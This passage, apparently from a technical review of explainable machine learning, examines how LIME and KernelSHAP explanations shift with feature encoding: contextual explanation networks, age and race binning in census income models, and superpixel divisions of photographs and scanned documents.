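However, this comparison is uneven, because LIME explained a finished classifier whose predictions never changed, while each noise level required training a new CEN on the noisy features, with different predictions. The rising curves therefore show how much worse predictions get when they have to go through bad features, not how the explanation of a given prediction changes. A hospital with an accurate scan classifier and unreliable patient records would probably not want to replace the classifier with a worse one just to learn that the records are unreliable, though it could train a CEN on the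 side as a check.

### When LIME recovers a network's own explanation

A CEN is useful for testing LIME because its true linear model, $\theta(x)$, is known and can be compared with the weights that LIME estimates from the CEN's predictions.

Al-Shedivat and colleagues prove a theorem about this comparison for the two-class case. The theorem assumes that LIME draws its perturbations from close around the input and its features, and that it fits the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, rather than the probability $p$. It also assumes that the encoder is Lipschitz, meaning that the explanation changes by at most a fixed multiple $L$ of the change in the input.

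If only the features change, the encoder returns the same $\theta(x)$, so the log-odds are exactly a weighted sum of the features. Least squares then recovers the weights if the perturbations vary in enough directions. If the input changes as well, the Lipschitz condition keeps the encoder's linear model close to the original one.

Standard LIME fits probabilities, so very close to the input its weights are the CEN's weights multiplied by $p(1-p)$, which is 0.07 when $p$ is 0.92. This keeps the ranking of the features but makes the weights far smaller.

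The formal statement is weaker than the summary that LIME recovers the explanation. It bounds the probability that LIME's weights $\hat\theta$ miss the CEN's weights $\theta^*$ by more than a distance $t$:

$$\Pr\bigl(\lVert\hat\theta-\theta^*\rVert>t\bigr)\le\delta_{K,L}(t),\qquad \delta_{K,L}(t)\to 0\ \text{ as }\ t\to\infty,$$

where $K$ is now the number of perturbations. This makes very large misses unlikely. It doesn't say that the miss shrinks to zero as the perturbations move closer to the input, and sometimes it doesn't shrink. Take a CEN whose input is a single number $x$, which is also its only interpretable feature, and let the encoder return a weight equal to $x$ and a constant of zero. The log-odds are then $x\cdot x=x^2$. At $x=1$, the CEN's own explanation has a weight of 1. LIME varies $x$ slightly around 1 and fits a straight line to $x^2$, which gives a weight of 2 and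 a constant of −1. Closer perturbations only bring the weight nearer to 2.

Both answers are correct. LIME measures how the output responds when the number changes, including the effect of any change in the model the encoder selects, while the CEN's explanation gives only the weight used in the last step. The same difference can arise with the digits, because the 400 pixels come from the same image that the encoder receives. In the Ugandan case, one can change a survey answer without changing the satellite image, and LIME then recovers the CEN's weights.

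The theorem applies only to CENs. Al-Shedivat and colleagues point out that it guarantees nothing when LIME explains an ordinary CNN or LSTM, which contains no linear model for LIME to recover.

### When the encoder does all the work

A CEN can also predict accurately without using the interpretable features. If its encoder can identify the digit from the image alone, the CEN could learn ten linear models, each with a large constant in favour of a different digit, and select the right one for each image.

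Al-Shedivat and colleagues identify this failure themselves and reproduce it with artificial data. The points belong to two classes and have two interpretable features, but the encoder receives a third coordinate that alone separates the classes. With a dictionary of two linear models, the CEN used each model only for points of one class, and neither model separated the classes.

This weakens the case for using accuracy as a warning sign. According to the longer paper, high predictive performance from a CEN would indicate a meaningful signal in the features. But a CEN that ignored its features would also perform well, and its accuracy would stay flat when noise was added to them, as LIME's did. The error rates rose in the noise test, so those networks depended on their features to some extent. The results on clean features nevertheless suggest that the encoder accounts for most of their accuracy.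 The table gives error rates in per cent; CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

| Data | Features | One linear model | CEN | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Pixels | 8.00 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| MNIST digits | HOG | 2.98 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | Pixels | 60.1 | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | HOG | 48.6 | 9.2 | 9.4 |
| IMDB reviews | Word counts | 13.3 | 6.9 | 13.2 |
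| IMDB reviews | Topics | 17.1 | 7.8 | 13.2 |

Using HOG values instead of pixels as features cuts a single linear model's error on the digits by almost two thirds, but it cuts the CEN's error by only 0.03 percentage points, or three images out of 10,000. A reader couldn't tell from the CEN's accuracy alone that HOG values are much more informative than pixels.

The IMDB figures in the table come from the workshop paper. A pre-journal version of the longer paper reports lower errors for the CENs, 5.92% with word counts and 6.25% with topics. The final 2020 version changes the features again, to 2,000 words or 200 topics. The CEN's lead looks larger than it should in every version that uses an LSTM baseline error of 13.2%, because earlier researchers had reached 8.1% with similar LSTMs, according to the workshop paper itself.

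### Measuring whether the features matter

The proposed remedy is to make the class hard to predict from the explanation alone. Al-Shedivat and colleagues measure this difficulty by the conditional entropy $H(Y\mid\theta)$, the average uncertainty about the class $Y$ that remains when you know which linear model the encoder produced but haven't seen the features. It is zero bits if each linear model is used for only one class. With ten equally common digits, it reaches its maximum of $\log_2 10\approx 3.32$ bits when the linear model gives no information about the digit.

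Training then rewards the CEN for high entropy as well as for accurate predictions. To estimate the entropy, one applies the linear model for a training example to other plausible feature values, such as slightly altered copies of the original ones, and averages the predictions. The entropy is low if the predicted class stays the same whatever the features are. On the artificial data, rewarding entropy was enough to make the CEN use linear models that separated the two classes within each context.

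Accuracy and entropy have to be read together. A CEN with high accuracy and low entropy isn't using its features. Low accuracy with high entropy suggests that the features don't predict the class, at least not through a linear model. In its noise test, the workshop paper reports only accuracy for the digit and review networks.

Al-Shedivat and colleagues also derive a lower bound on how much the features contribute. If a CEN's accuracy is at least $1-\varepsilon$ and its conditional entropy at least $\delta$, then

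$$\text{accuracy}(z,\theta)-\text{accuracy}(\theta)\;\ge\;\frac{\delta-1}{\log|Y|}-\varepsilon,$$

where $|Y|$ is the number of classes. The left side is the accuracy with both the features and the linear model, minus the best accuracy possible from the linear model alone. The bound follows from Fano's inequality, a result from information theory. It implies that anyone who guesses the class from $\theta$ alone is wrong at least $(\delta-1)/\log|Y|$ of the time, with logarithms to base 2. Their accuracy is therefore at most one minus that fraction, and subtracting it from $1-\varepsilon$ gives the bound.

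With an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01, it works out as follows.

| Entropy δ, in bits | Bound for two classes | Bound for ten classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.01 | −0.31 |
| 1 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| 2 | impossible | 0.29 |
| 3.32 | impossible | 0.69 |

For two classes, the entropy is at most one bit and $\log_2 2$ is 1, so the bound is at most $-\varepsilon$. The bound therefore can't guarantee that the features contribute anything to a classifier of good and bad reviews, or of poor and non-poor households, however well the CEN performs.

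The weakness comes from the 1 in the numerator. Fano's inequality includes a term for the uncertainty about whether the guess is right, and the simplified version replaces that term with its maximum, one bit. For two classes, the full inequality is $h(e)\ge\delta$, where $e$ is the error rate of a guess from $\theta$ alone and $h(e)=-e\log_2 e-(1-e)\log_2(1-e)$. At an entropy of one bit, $e$ must be 0.5, so the features must contribute at least $0.5-\varepsilon$.

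The full inequality can be applied to the Ugandan case. Al-Shedivat and colleagues estimate the entropy at about 77% for the first linear model and 72% for the second, and say that these values and the CEN's accuracy make them confident in the explanations. If the percentages are shares of one bit, someone who knew only which model the encoder had chosen, and always guessed the more common label, would be wrong 22.5% of the time for the first and 19.9% for the second. The CEN as a whole is wrong 18.5% of the time. On these figures, the survey answers add only about four percentage points of accuracy in one group and one or two in the other, which gives less reason for confidence than an entropy of 77% suggests. The estimates are rough, though, and hard to reconcile with the accuracy of only 62.5% for a logistic regression on features of the satellite images alone.

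The simple bound is useful for ten classes because, with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01, it becomes positive once the entropy exceeds about 1.03 bits. The digit CEN with pixel features has an error rate of 0.76%. If its entropy were two bits, the pixels would have to contribute at least 29 percentage points of its accuracy.

That guarantee would apply to the 400 pixels as a group, but not to any single pixel's weight. Weight could still shift from a noisy pixel to a cleaner neighbour, as it did from "must see" to "funny" in the worked example, without lowering the accuracy or entropy much.

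## Age and race regrouped in income models

Grouping a feature's values differently can also change an explanation, even when the features contain no noise. Analysts often record age in ten-year bands or combine small racial groups into "other", usually for reasons unrelated to explanations. The effect depends on where the bands are used. In LIME's default version for tables, only the surrogate uses bands, so the model and its input stay unchanged. The main experiments on income data instead either round inputs such as age before the model receives them or train a new model on the bands.

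### What LIME keeps of a person's age

Suppose a quarter of the people in the reference data are 28 or younger, a quarter are 29 to 37, a quarter are 38 to 48, and the rest are older. When LIME explains a prediction for a 40-year-old woman, its age feature is 1 for anyone aged 38 to 48 and 0 for everyone else.

Reducing the age ranges to "same as hers" or "not" makes 20 and 70 indistinguishable, like 3 and 40 in the earlier example. Sokol and Flach point out that cutting age into ranges has already made 38 and 48 indistinguishable. They consider the reduction to on and off particularly damaging because it can discard information that well-chosen ranges captured.

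A 0 can therefore give the model an age of 22 or 66, depending on which range LIME picks. LIME then draws the age from a normal distribution cut off at the edges of that range, using the mean and variance of the reference data within it. It draws each numerical column separately, so it ignores any correlation between columns such as age and working hours.

Sokol and Flach suggest drawing complete rows of real values instead, then converting them into ones and zeros. This avoids the random conversion back to real values. However, the rows no longer cluster around the person automatically, so the sampling method has to keep them close.

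An advantage of the reduction is that weights can be compared directly when all the features run from 0 to 1, as Sokol and Flach (2020) note in *LIMEtree*. A weight per year of age and a weight per hour of work have different units, so their sizes are a poor guide to which feature matters more.

### How the other ranges affect the weight

With one on/off feature, least squares gives a simple result:

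$$w=\bar f_{\text{same range}}-\bar f_{\text{other ranges}}.$$

The weight is the model's average output in the person's own range minus its average output everywhere else. Suppose there are three ranges, and the model's output averages 0.2 in the lowest, 0.8 in the person's and 0.8 in the highest. If the lowest and highest ranges contain equally many samples, their combined average is 0.5 and the weight is 0.3. If the lowest range has three times as many samples as the highest, the combined average falls to (3 × 0.2 + 0.8)/4 = 0.35 and the weight rises to 0.45, even though the model, the person and the boundaries of the person's range haven't changed.

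LIME's default sampling picks every range equally often, which seems to prevent this but makes the weight depend on the number of ranges. If the lower range is split into three, each with an average output of 0.2, LIME will draw three samples there for every one in the upper range. The weight becomes 0.45, even though the new boundaries are far from the person's age.

Sokol and Flach solve the least-squares problem for two features and reach a stronger conclusion. They say that samples sharing neither range with the person affect only the surrogate's constant, so the boundaries on either side of the person's own value matter most. But these samples leave the weights unchanged only if the surrogate has no constant. In the example, such a surrogate would give a weight of 0.8 whatever happened in the other ranges. LIME fits a constant, so every sample affects the weights.

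As a remedy, Sokol and Flach propose letting a decision tree choose the boundaries, so that each cut falls where the output changes. They compared trees with quartile ranges on four public datasets, measuring how uniform the outcomes were inside each cell of the grid. On the Boston house prices, a tree with 80 cells did better than quartile ranges with 441. On a diabetes dataset, a tree with 224 cells did better than quartile ranges with 428. The test favours the trees, because they were fitted to the same outcomes used for scoring, while quartiles ignore outcomes. Sokol and Flach also used real outcomes instead of a model's predictions, so the result shows that trees use cells efficiently but not that they lead to better explanations.

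### A formula for the size of the weight

Garreau and von Luxburg derive the weights that tabular LIME approaches as the number of perturbations grows. If the model is itself a weighted sum of the original features, the weight of feature $j$ is

$$\beta_j=\lambda_j\Bigl(m_{\text{own}}-\frac{1}{p-1}\sum_{b\ne\text{own}}m_b\Bigr),$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the model's slope for that feature, $p$ is the number of ranges and $m_b$ is the mean of the values LIME draws from range $b$. The part in brackets depends only on the ranges. It compares the middle of the person's range with the middles of the others.

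Suppose a model's output rises by 0.01 with each year of age, and people's ages are spread evenly between 20 and 60. Four equal age ranges are each ten years wide, with mean ages of 25, 35, 45 and 55. Five equal ranges are each eight years wide, with mean ages of 24, 32, 40, 48 and 56. If the feature is exact age instead, KernelSHAP's weight on it is 0.01 times the difference between the person's age and the average age of 40.

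| Person's age | LIME, four ranges | LIME, five ranges | KernelSHAP, exact ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | −0.07 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| 41 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 49 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 59 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 |

With four age ranges, a 39-year-old and a 41-year-old get opposite explanations even though the model treats them almost identically, while the 41-year-old and a 49-year-old get the same explanation. With five ranges, age disappears from the explanation for anyone in the middle range. Garreau and von Luxburg produced the same effect in an experiment with ten features and evenly spread data. Changing from four ranges to five moved all ten weights close to zero, although the model used every feature. They consider this a defect because changing the grouping shouldn't erase a meaningful feature.

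They also prove that, apart from sampling noise, LIME gives the same explanation to everyone whose features all fall in the same ranges. The explanation is therefore stable when a value changes within its range, but it can jump when the value crosses a boundary. This also limits fidelity, because the model may give different outputs to two people in the same ranges, and one surrogate can't match both.

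Some of Garreau and von Luxburg's results are reassuring. When the model is linear, the explanation's weights are proportional to the model's slopes, and a feature that the model ignores gets a weight of zero. The kernel width has no effect on the weights for linear models. For other models, changing the kernel width can reverse the sign of a weight, as they showed with a wine dataset.

In their earlier analysis of a simplified tabular LIME, Garreau and von Luxburg tested the model $10x_1-10x_2$, which depends equally strongly on two features. LIME gave them weights of about 11.4 and −4.1. With a narrower kernel, the second feature vanished from the explanation. Garreau and von Luxburg concluded that people shouldn't read much into the size of a weight.

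When a model is built from decision trees, which are common for income data, LIME can also give weight to a feature that doesn't affect the person's prediction. Suppose a model returns 1 for people who are aged 38 to 48 and in the top quarter for working hours, and 0 for everyone else. A 40-year-old who works very few hours would get 0 at any age. With two features and the default kernel, LIME gives her age a weight of about 0.23, because a quarter of the perturbations in her age range land in the top range for hours and return 1, while none outside her age range do. Garreau and von Luxburg found this artefact in a real regression tree. They expect it to be less visible with many features, because fewer of the tree's regions would match the person's ranges by chance.

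### New models trained on the bands

Outside LIME, people usually regroup values before the data reach the model. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) studied how this affects SHAP, using data from the American Community Survey (ACS), a large household survey. They used 46,144 records from Virginia to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, and 25,524 to predict whether someone has public health insurance. The model was XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees.

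In one set of tests, a new model was trained each time the bands changed. With few age bands, age received small SHAP weights, and with more bands its average weight and rank both rose. This is expected, because a model given only "under 50" or "50 and over" gets less information from age and has to rely on other features.

With five or ten age bands, the rank of age changed by as many as 20 places for some people. When age had ranked first, it often fell by three to five places. But a feature that ranks first can only stay there or fall, so any change in its rank is a drop.

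Hwang and colleagues also regrouped race, starting from four categories (White, Black, Asian and other) and training new models that set one category against the rest. The average weight of race fell in every case. When Asian people were set against everyone else, race was the most important feature for far fewer people, but for those who remained, its average weight was higher than with four categories.

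Merging groups can hide a difference between them, as an invented example shows. Groups A, B and C make up 70%, 20% and 10% of the population, and a model adds 0.10 to the score of everyone in group A. If group membership is unrelated to the other features, the SHAP weight of the group is 0.10 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.03 for a member of A and 0.10 × (0 − 0.7) = −0.07 for a member of B. A new model trained with A and B merged adds their average, 0.078, to the score of everyone in the merged group, which contains 90% of the population. The weight is then 0.078 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.008 for members of both A and B, so the explanation for a member of B changes from a clear disadvantage to a tiny advantage.

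In this example, the new model treats A and B alike, so the small weights describe it correctly. In all tests that retrain the model, the explanations likewise describe a new model. These tests show that regrouping changes what a model learns, but they can't show that the explanation of an unchanged prediction depends on the grouping.

### The same model with regrouped inputs

Hwang and colleagues address that question by keeping the model fixed. Their main example is one person from the income data, for whom age was the most important feature, with a weight of 0.99. They then divided age into 12 bands of equal width and replaced the person's age with the median age in the band. The weight fell to 0.37 and age dropped from first to fifth place. Both explanations added up to the same predicted class. (Another passage in the paper gives the original weight as −0.59, so the exact size of the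 drop is uncertain.)

They attribute the effect to how unusual a value looks. An age of 30 may be low for a set of loan applicants, whereas "under 50" is typical. In another example, from the insurance data, a 22-year-old's age became negligible once a band replaced the exact value.

This makes deliberate misuse possible. Hwang and colleagues imagine a company that wants to use age in its decisions without letting an auditor see how much it matters. The auditor can run SHAP, but on data the company has already prepared. The researchers used a program to search for age bands that moved age down the ranking while meeting a minimum fidelity. The chosen bands mostly hid age better than bands of equal width did. The drop in age's rank, compared with using exact ages, was largest with few bands and shrank as the number of bands grew.

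Fidelity here means the share of people for whom the weights still add up to the originally predicted class. For the income data, it was 88.6% with two bands and about 94.6% with seven. For the insurance data, it rose from 94.4% to 97.4%. SHAP weights have to account for the model's output on the input being explained, so an explanation fails this test roughly when the regrouped person would have received the other prediction. For the income data with two bands, that would be about one person in nine. The measure doesn't count changes in the output that leave the predicted class the same.

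Merging racial categories lowered fidelity much less, and it stayed between 98.0% and 99.7%. But combining White and Black people into one category brought the weight of race close to zero in the insurance data. Hwang and colleagues suspect that being White is a strong signal on its own and that merging dilutes it.

It is not entirely clear that the model stayed fixed in these searches. It did according to the description of the experiments, but in the formal definition of the attack, the model is always trained on the regrouped feature. The paper also doesn't explain what a fixed model receives in place of a merged racial category, which has no equivalent of a median age. The example of the single person is clearer evidence than the averages from the search.

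Hwang and colleagues recommend that audits also cover decisions about data preparation. An auditor with access to the exact ages could repeat the explanation with them and see whether age becomes more important again.

### A frozen forest and a control for chance

A change in a SHAP weight may also come from the random draw. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, tested this for KernelSHAP and LIME on UCI Adult, an extract from the 1994 US census that is widely used to predict incomes above $50,000. Patel trained a random forest that averages the outputs of 200 decision trees, then froze it. A digital fingerprint confirmed that the trees did not change during the study.

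Patel put a function in front of the forest to replace each age with the midpoint of its band. The six versions used three, five or ten bands, with either equal widths or equal numbers of people. With three equal-width bands, every age below 41.3 becomes 29.2. With three equally filled bands, the top band runs from 44 to 90, so the forest receives an age of 67 for a 45-year-old.

KernelSHAP and LIME explained predictions for the same 120 people with exact ages and with each set of bands. Patel switched off LIME's built-in division into quartiles, which would have put even the exact ages into bands. With exact ages, LIME's weight for age was therefore a slope, the change in the surrogate's output per standard deviation of age.

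The control was a rerun of each method on exact ages with a different random seed, so any change between those runs comes from sampling alone. The median change in the age weight was 0.00036 for KernelSHAP and 0.0023 for LIME. The table shows the change caused by each set of age bands divided by this sampling noise, and the median Spearman correlation between the importance rankings with exact ages and with bands.

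| Age bands | Predicted class changed | KernelSHAP: change relative to noise | LIME: change relative to noise | KernelSHAP: rank correlation | LIME: rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 5.8% | 59 | 3.2 | 0.979 | 0.986 |
| 5, equal width | 1.7% | 9.1 | 0.59 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| 10, equal width | 0.8% | 3.4 | 0.06 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 3, equally filled | 1.7% | 17 | 1.15 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
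| 5, equally filled | 3.3% | 9.9 | 0.99 | 0.993 | 0.993 |
| 10, equally filled | 0.8% | 2.4 | 0.10 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Exact ages, new seed | 0% | 1 | 1 | 0.997 | 0.944 |

KernelSHAP's age weight changed by 2.4 to 59 times its noise across all six versions. LIME's changed by more than its noise in only two versions, both with three bands. Without the control, all of LIME's changes would have looked like effects of the bands.

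KernelSHAP's factors are large largely because its noise is low. A factor of 59 corresponds to a median change of 0.0215, or about two percentage points of predicted probability, and a factor of 2.4 to less than a tenth of a point. The largest change is about 5% of the total feature weight, which Patel considers enough to reorder features in the middle of the ranking.

A ratio below 1 for LIME means that someone who ran it once with exact ages and once with bands, using new perturbations each time, couldn't tell the effect of the bands from chance. The bands may still have had an effect. Patel used the same random perturbations with exact ages and with bands, so most of the sampling noise cancels in that comparison, but not in the control, which compares different perturbations.

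Grouping ages into bands hardly changed the forest's predictions. The predicted class changed for one to seven of the 120 people, and the ROC-AUC, the probability that the forest scores a random high earner above a random low earner, never fell below 0.910, compared with 0.914 for exact ages. But depending on the version, 45% to 94% of people kept their predicted class while their KernelSHAP weight for age changed more than it did in 95% of the control runs. Checking only the forest's accuracy would not have revealed these changes.

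LIME's fidelity did not reveal the change in weights either, since its median R-squared stayed between 0.543 and 0.545 in all versions, including the one in which the age weight moved by three times the noise. Switching LIME's quartiles back on raised the median to about 0.62, so on/off ranges fitted this forest better than straight lines did, even though they lose information.

### Rounding the feature also changes the input

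Patel proves that, for KernelSHAP, it is wrong to describe these results as the effect of different features on the explanation of a fixed model.

KernelSHAP evaluates the effect of a feature by mixing two rows. Features switched on take their values from the person, and features switched off take theirs from another row in a background sample. If the person is 38 and the background row has an age of 52, the age in each mixed row is either 38 or 52. With three bands of equal width, the function in front of the forest turns these into 29.2 and 53.5. Rounding both ages before the mixing would give the forest exactly the same rows.

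In symbols, let $q$ be the rounding, $x$ the person, $b$ a background row and $S$ the set of features that are switched on. Rounding affects one column only, so it makes no difference whether it comes before or after the mixing:

$$q(\text{mix}(x,b,S))=\text{mix}(q(x),q(b),S).$$

This holds for every background row and every set of features, and therefore for the explanation as a whole:

$$\text{KernelSHAP}(f\circ q,\;x,\;B)=\text{KernelSHAP}(f,\;q(x),\;q(B)),$$

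where $f$ is the forest, $f\circ q$ is the forest with the rounding in front of it and $B$ is the background sample. Patel calculated both sides for 12 people and two sets of bands and found no difference at all.

KernelSHAP therefore explains the original forest's output for a person aged 29.2, compared with a background of people whose ages are also rounded. Some of the change in the weights may correctly describe how the forest treats this different person. An experiment that freezes a model and rounds its input cannot separate this from an effect of the features alone. The same should apply to Hwang and colleagues' example with 12 bands, if their version of SHAP mixes rows in this way.

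The proof fails for LIME. With quartile binning turned off, LIME samples exact ages and fits a line to them, but the model computes its outputs from rounded ages. Rounding the person's age and the training data beforehand would mean fitting the line to different ages. When Patel compared rounding inside the model with rounding beforehand, the weights differed by up to 0.016.

### Why KernelSHAP moved more than LIME

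KernelSHAP's age weight, measured as a share of the total weight of all features, changed 3 to 14 times as much as LIME's. Patel offers three explanations, which could all be true.

One difference is that KernelSHAP's feature weights must add up to the gap between the person's output and the average output, so any change in the output has to be distributed among the features. In LIME, the constant can absorb it. This fits the finding that KernelSHAP's age weight tended to change more when the predicted probability changed more, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.76. For LIME, the typical correlation was about 0.10.

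Alternatively, LIME may smooth out the bands. Rounding turns the forest's response to age into a step function, and a straight line fitted across several steps mostly follows their overall slope.

Both mechanisms appear in the earlier model that adds 0.01 per year of age, with people spread evenly between 20 and 60. Rounding ages to the midpoints of four ten-year bands changes both 41 and 49 to 45, so KernelSHAP's weight rises from 0.01 to 0.05 for the 41-year-old and falls from 0.09 to 0.05 for the 49-year-old. LIME without quartiles fits a line to the step function that rounding produces. If its perturbed ages are spread evenly over the same range, the slope for both people is $1-1/4^2$, or 94%, of the original.

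The remaining explanation is that LIME's sampling noise hides an effect of similar size. The data offer little support for this, at least with ten bands. The comparison uses the same perturbations with and without bands, so a large effect would show up despite the noise, but LIME's median change with ten bands was only 0.0001 to 0.0002.

Patel proposes repeating the test with narrower kernels. If LIME smooths over the steps, the effect of the bands should appear once the kernel is narrower than a band. If noise is hiding the effect, narrowing the kernel should not reveal it.

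Whether KernelSHAP's stronger response is a fault depends on what the explanation is for. The weight should change with the rounding if it is meant to show how the forest treated the input it received, but that change is an error if the weight is meant to show how much a person's actual age mattered.

### Why one study found large changes in rank and the other didn't

Hwang and colleagues report ranking changes of up to 20 places, whereas Patel found that rankings barely changed and that the top three features had a median overlap of 100%. These results are compatible, mainly because they describe different things.

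The 20-place change is an extreme among thousands of people, while Patel's figures are medians over 120. A median doesn't show the largest changes, and a sample of 120 may not include any extreme cases. Even so, with three equal-width age bands, age's rank changed by at least one place for 80% of people in Patel's data under KernelSHAP.

Spearman correlation also makes such moves look small. With 12 features, swapping two neighbours gives a correlation of 0.993, and moving one feature by two places gives 0.979, the values in Patel's table. If age had fallen from first to fifth place, as it did for Hwang and colleagues' example person, the correlation would still have been 0.93. A fall from first to last would give 0.54. When only one feature has changed, its rank and weight are more informative than a correlation over the whole list.

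The studies also encode categorical features differently. Patel kept each one, such as occupation, as a single column, so there were 12 features to rank and none could fall by more than 11 places. Hwang and colleagues gave each category its own column. Their income data had only eight original features, so a shift of 20 places must refer to a ranking of these columns. Many of the columns probably have weights close to zero, in which case a small change in the weight of age can move it many places.

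The shifts of 20 places also come from the tests with newly trained models. Patel ran a smaller experiment of this kind, training a second forest on banded ages and explaining predictions for 60 people. KernelSHAP's weight for age changed about twice as much as with the frozen forest and five bands. Retraining seems to increase the change, although the experiment can't separate the effect of the new model from that of the new features.

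Other differences are harder to assess. XGBoost and a random forest may respond differently to a small change in age, and a survey from 2018 differs from a census extract from 1994. The value used to represent each age band also matters. Hwang and colleagues used the median age, while Patel used the midpoint. When Patel tried medians with five equal-width bands, KernelSHAP's change grew by a third and LIME's shrank by four fifths. Patel studied only one feature of one dataset with one kind of model, so the small changes in rank may not hold for other data.

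## Documents and photographs divided into different regions

Most of the income experiments couldn't isolate the effect of the features, because rounding a person's age usually changed the model's input. Isolating this effect is easier with images. Dividing the same photograph into 16 regions or 300 changes the features, and therefore the perturbations that LIME can make, but leaves the classifier, the original image and the prediction unchanged.

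### How Quickshift and SLIC form superpixels

Both algorithms represent each pixel of a colour image as five numbers, three for its colour and two for its position, and group pixels with similar numbers.

Quickshift, LIME's default, finds dense clusters by estimating how many similar pixels surround each pixel, then linking each pixel to its nearest neighbour with a higher density. These links lead to local peaks in density. Quickshift then cuts every link longer than a set maximum, and the groups of pixels that remain connected are the superpixels. A user can change the maximum distance and the width of the neighbourhood, but can't specify the number of superpixels.

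SLIC (simple linear iterative clustering) starts from the number. Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, describe the steps. For $k$ superpixels in an image of $N$ pixels, SLIC places $k$ centres on a regular grid with a spacing of $S=\sqrt{N/k}$. It then assigns each pixel to the closest centre nearby, using the distance

$$D=\sqrt{d_c^2+\left(\frac{d_s}{S}\right)^2m^2},$$

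where $d_c$ is the difference in colour, $d_s$ is the distance within the image and $m$ sets how much position counts. Each centre moves to the average of its pixels, and the procedure repeats until the centres settle. With 49 superpixels in an image of 224 by 224 pixels, $S$ is 32. A large $m$ gives compact, nearly square patches, and a small one lets the patches follow edges in the image.

The way an image is divided determines how many features there are and what each one represents. If a superpixel contains the end of a word and a strip of blank margin, LIME always hides the two together, so adding more perturbations cannot separate their effects.

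### What the weights approach

Garreau and Mardaoui, whose shape detector appeared in the worked example, also derived the values that LIME's weights approach as the number of perturbed images grows. With a very wide kernel, all perturbations count almost equally, so, as in the worked example, a region's weight approaches the average change in the output when the region is added to different subsets of the others. A new division therefore changes the weight both because LIME hides a different piece of the image and because different pieces of the rest are missing when it does.

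The result is especially simple if the model is a weighted sum of pixel values:

$$\beta_j=\sum_{u\in J_j}\lambda_u\,(\xi_u-\bar\xi_u).$$

Here $\beta_j$ is the weight of region $j$, $J_j$ is the set of its pixels, $\lambda_u$ is the model's weight for pixel $u$, $\xi_u$ is the pixel's value and $\bar\xi_u$ is its value when hidden. The kernel width has no effect on $\beta_j$. If LIME hides regions by turning them black, $\bar\xi_u$ is zero and each pixel contributes a fixed amount, $\lambda_u\xi_u$, to whichever region contains it.

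Even when the weights are exact, the way an input is divided can change which region ranks first. Take an image of four patches that contribute 0.30 and 0.10 in the top row and −0.20 and 0.05 in the bottom row. Splitting the image into rows gives weights of 0.40 for the top and −0.15 for the bottom. Splitting it into columns gives 0.10 for the left and 0.15 for the right. The top-left patch has the largest contribution, but it belongs to the top-ranked region only when the image is split into rows. Both pairs of weights add up to 0.25, the total contribution of the four patches.

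Garreau and Mardaoui found that LIME partly treats neural networks as weighted sums of pixels, although they aren't. They compared LIME with integrated gradients, a method that gives every pixel its own value. Integrated gradients moves from the image to the fully hidden version in small steps, averages the gradient of the output with respect to each pixel along the way, and multiplies that average by the change in the pixel. The sum of these values over a superpixel approximates LIME's weight for that superpixel.

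The overlap between the two lists of top five superpixels is the number of superpixels in both lists divided by the number in at least one. For 1,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, the overlap was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.71 for one with 12 layers. For larger photographs, it was 0.43 with the network MobileNetV2 and 0.35 with InceptionV3, compared with about 0.05 for a random list. An overlap of 0.35 means the lists share between two and three of their five superpixels.

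Where the approximation holds, one could calculate the pixel values once and add them up for any division. The approximation is less accurate for large networks, and it fails completely for a random forest, whose gradient is zero almost everywhere. In these models the output depends on combinations of pixels, so the explanation depends on whether a boundary separates pixels in the same combination, as it did for the shape detector.

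### Nine ways to divide a scanned page

Superpixel algorithms suit photographs because objects in them often differ in colour from their surroundings. A scanned invoice consists of small dark marks on a pale background, arranged in text blocks, columns and tables. Telnoff and colleagues tested how much this difference affects LIME.

They trained ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, on RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 greyscale scans in 16 categories. They then explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms, which look alike and which the network often confuses. LIME hid regions by turning them black, and the surrogate had no penalty on its weights.

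The researchers compared Quickshift and SLIC with seven other ways of dividing the page. One used only the boxes that text-recognition software draws around pieces of text. Another used a four-by-four grid that ignored the text. The other five kept the text boxes whole and divided the rest of the page with increasingly fine grids, starting with a "1×1 grid", which makes everything outside the boxes a single region.

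They used two scores to check whether the top-ranked regions affect the network's confidence. For the deletion score, they blacked out the regions of the full page one by one, from most to least important, and recorded the network's confidence after each step. The score is the area under the resulting curve, and a low score is good because it means confidence fell quickly. For the insertion score, they started with a fully hidden page and restored the regions in the same order, so a high score is good.

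The last column below is the insertion score minus the deletion score. A deletion curve read backwards is an insertion curve for the opposite order, so a random order has the same expected score on both. The difference therefore measures how much better than random the ranking is.

| Division of the page | Repeatability (Spearman) | R-squared | Insertion | Deletion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
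| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 | 0.007 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 | 0.285 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 | 0.733 |
| 4×4 grid, ignoring text | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 | 0.463 |
| Text boxes and 1×1 grid | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 | −0.180 |
| Text boxes and 4×4 grid | 0.843 | 0.328 | 0.522 | 0.133 | 0.389 |
| Text boxes and 10×10 grid | 0.763 | 0.244 | 0.389 | 0.084 | 0.305 |
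| Text boxes and 20×10 grid | 0.688 | 0.266 | 0.304 | 0.086 | 0.218 |
| Text boxes and 30×10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 | 0.176 |

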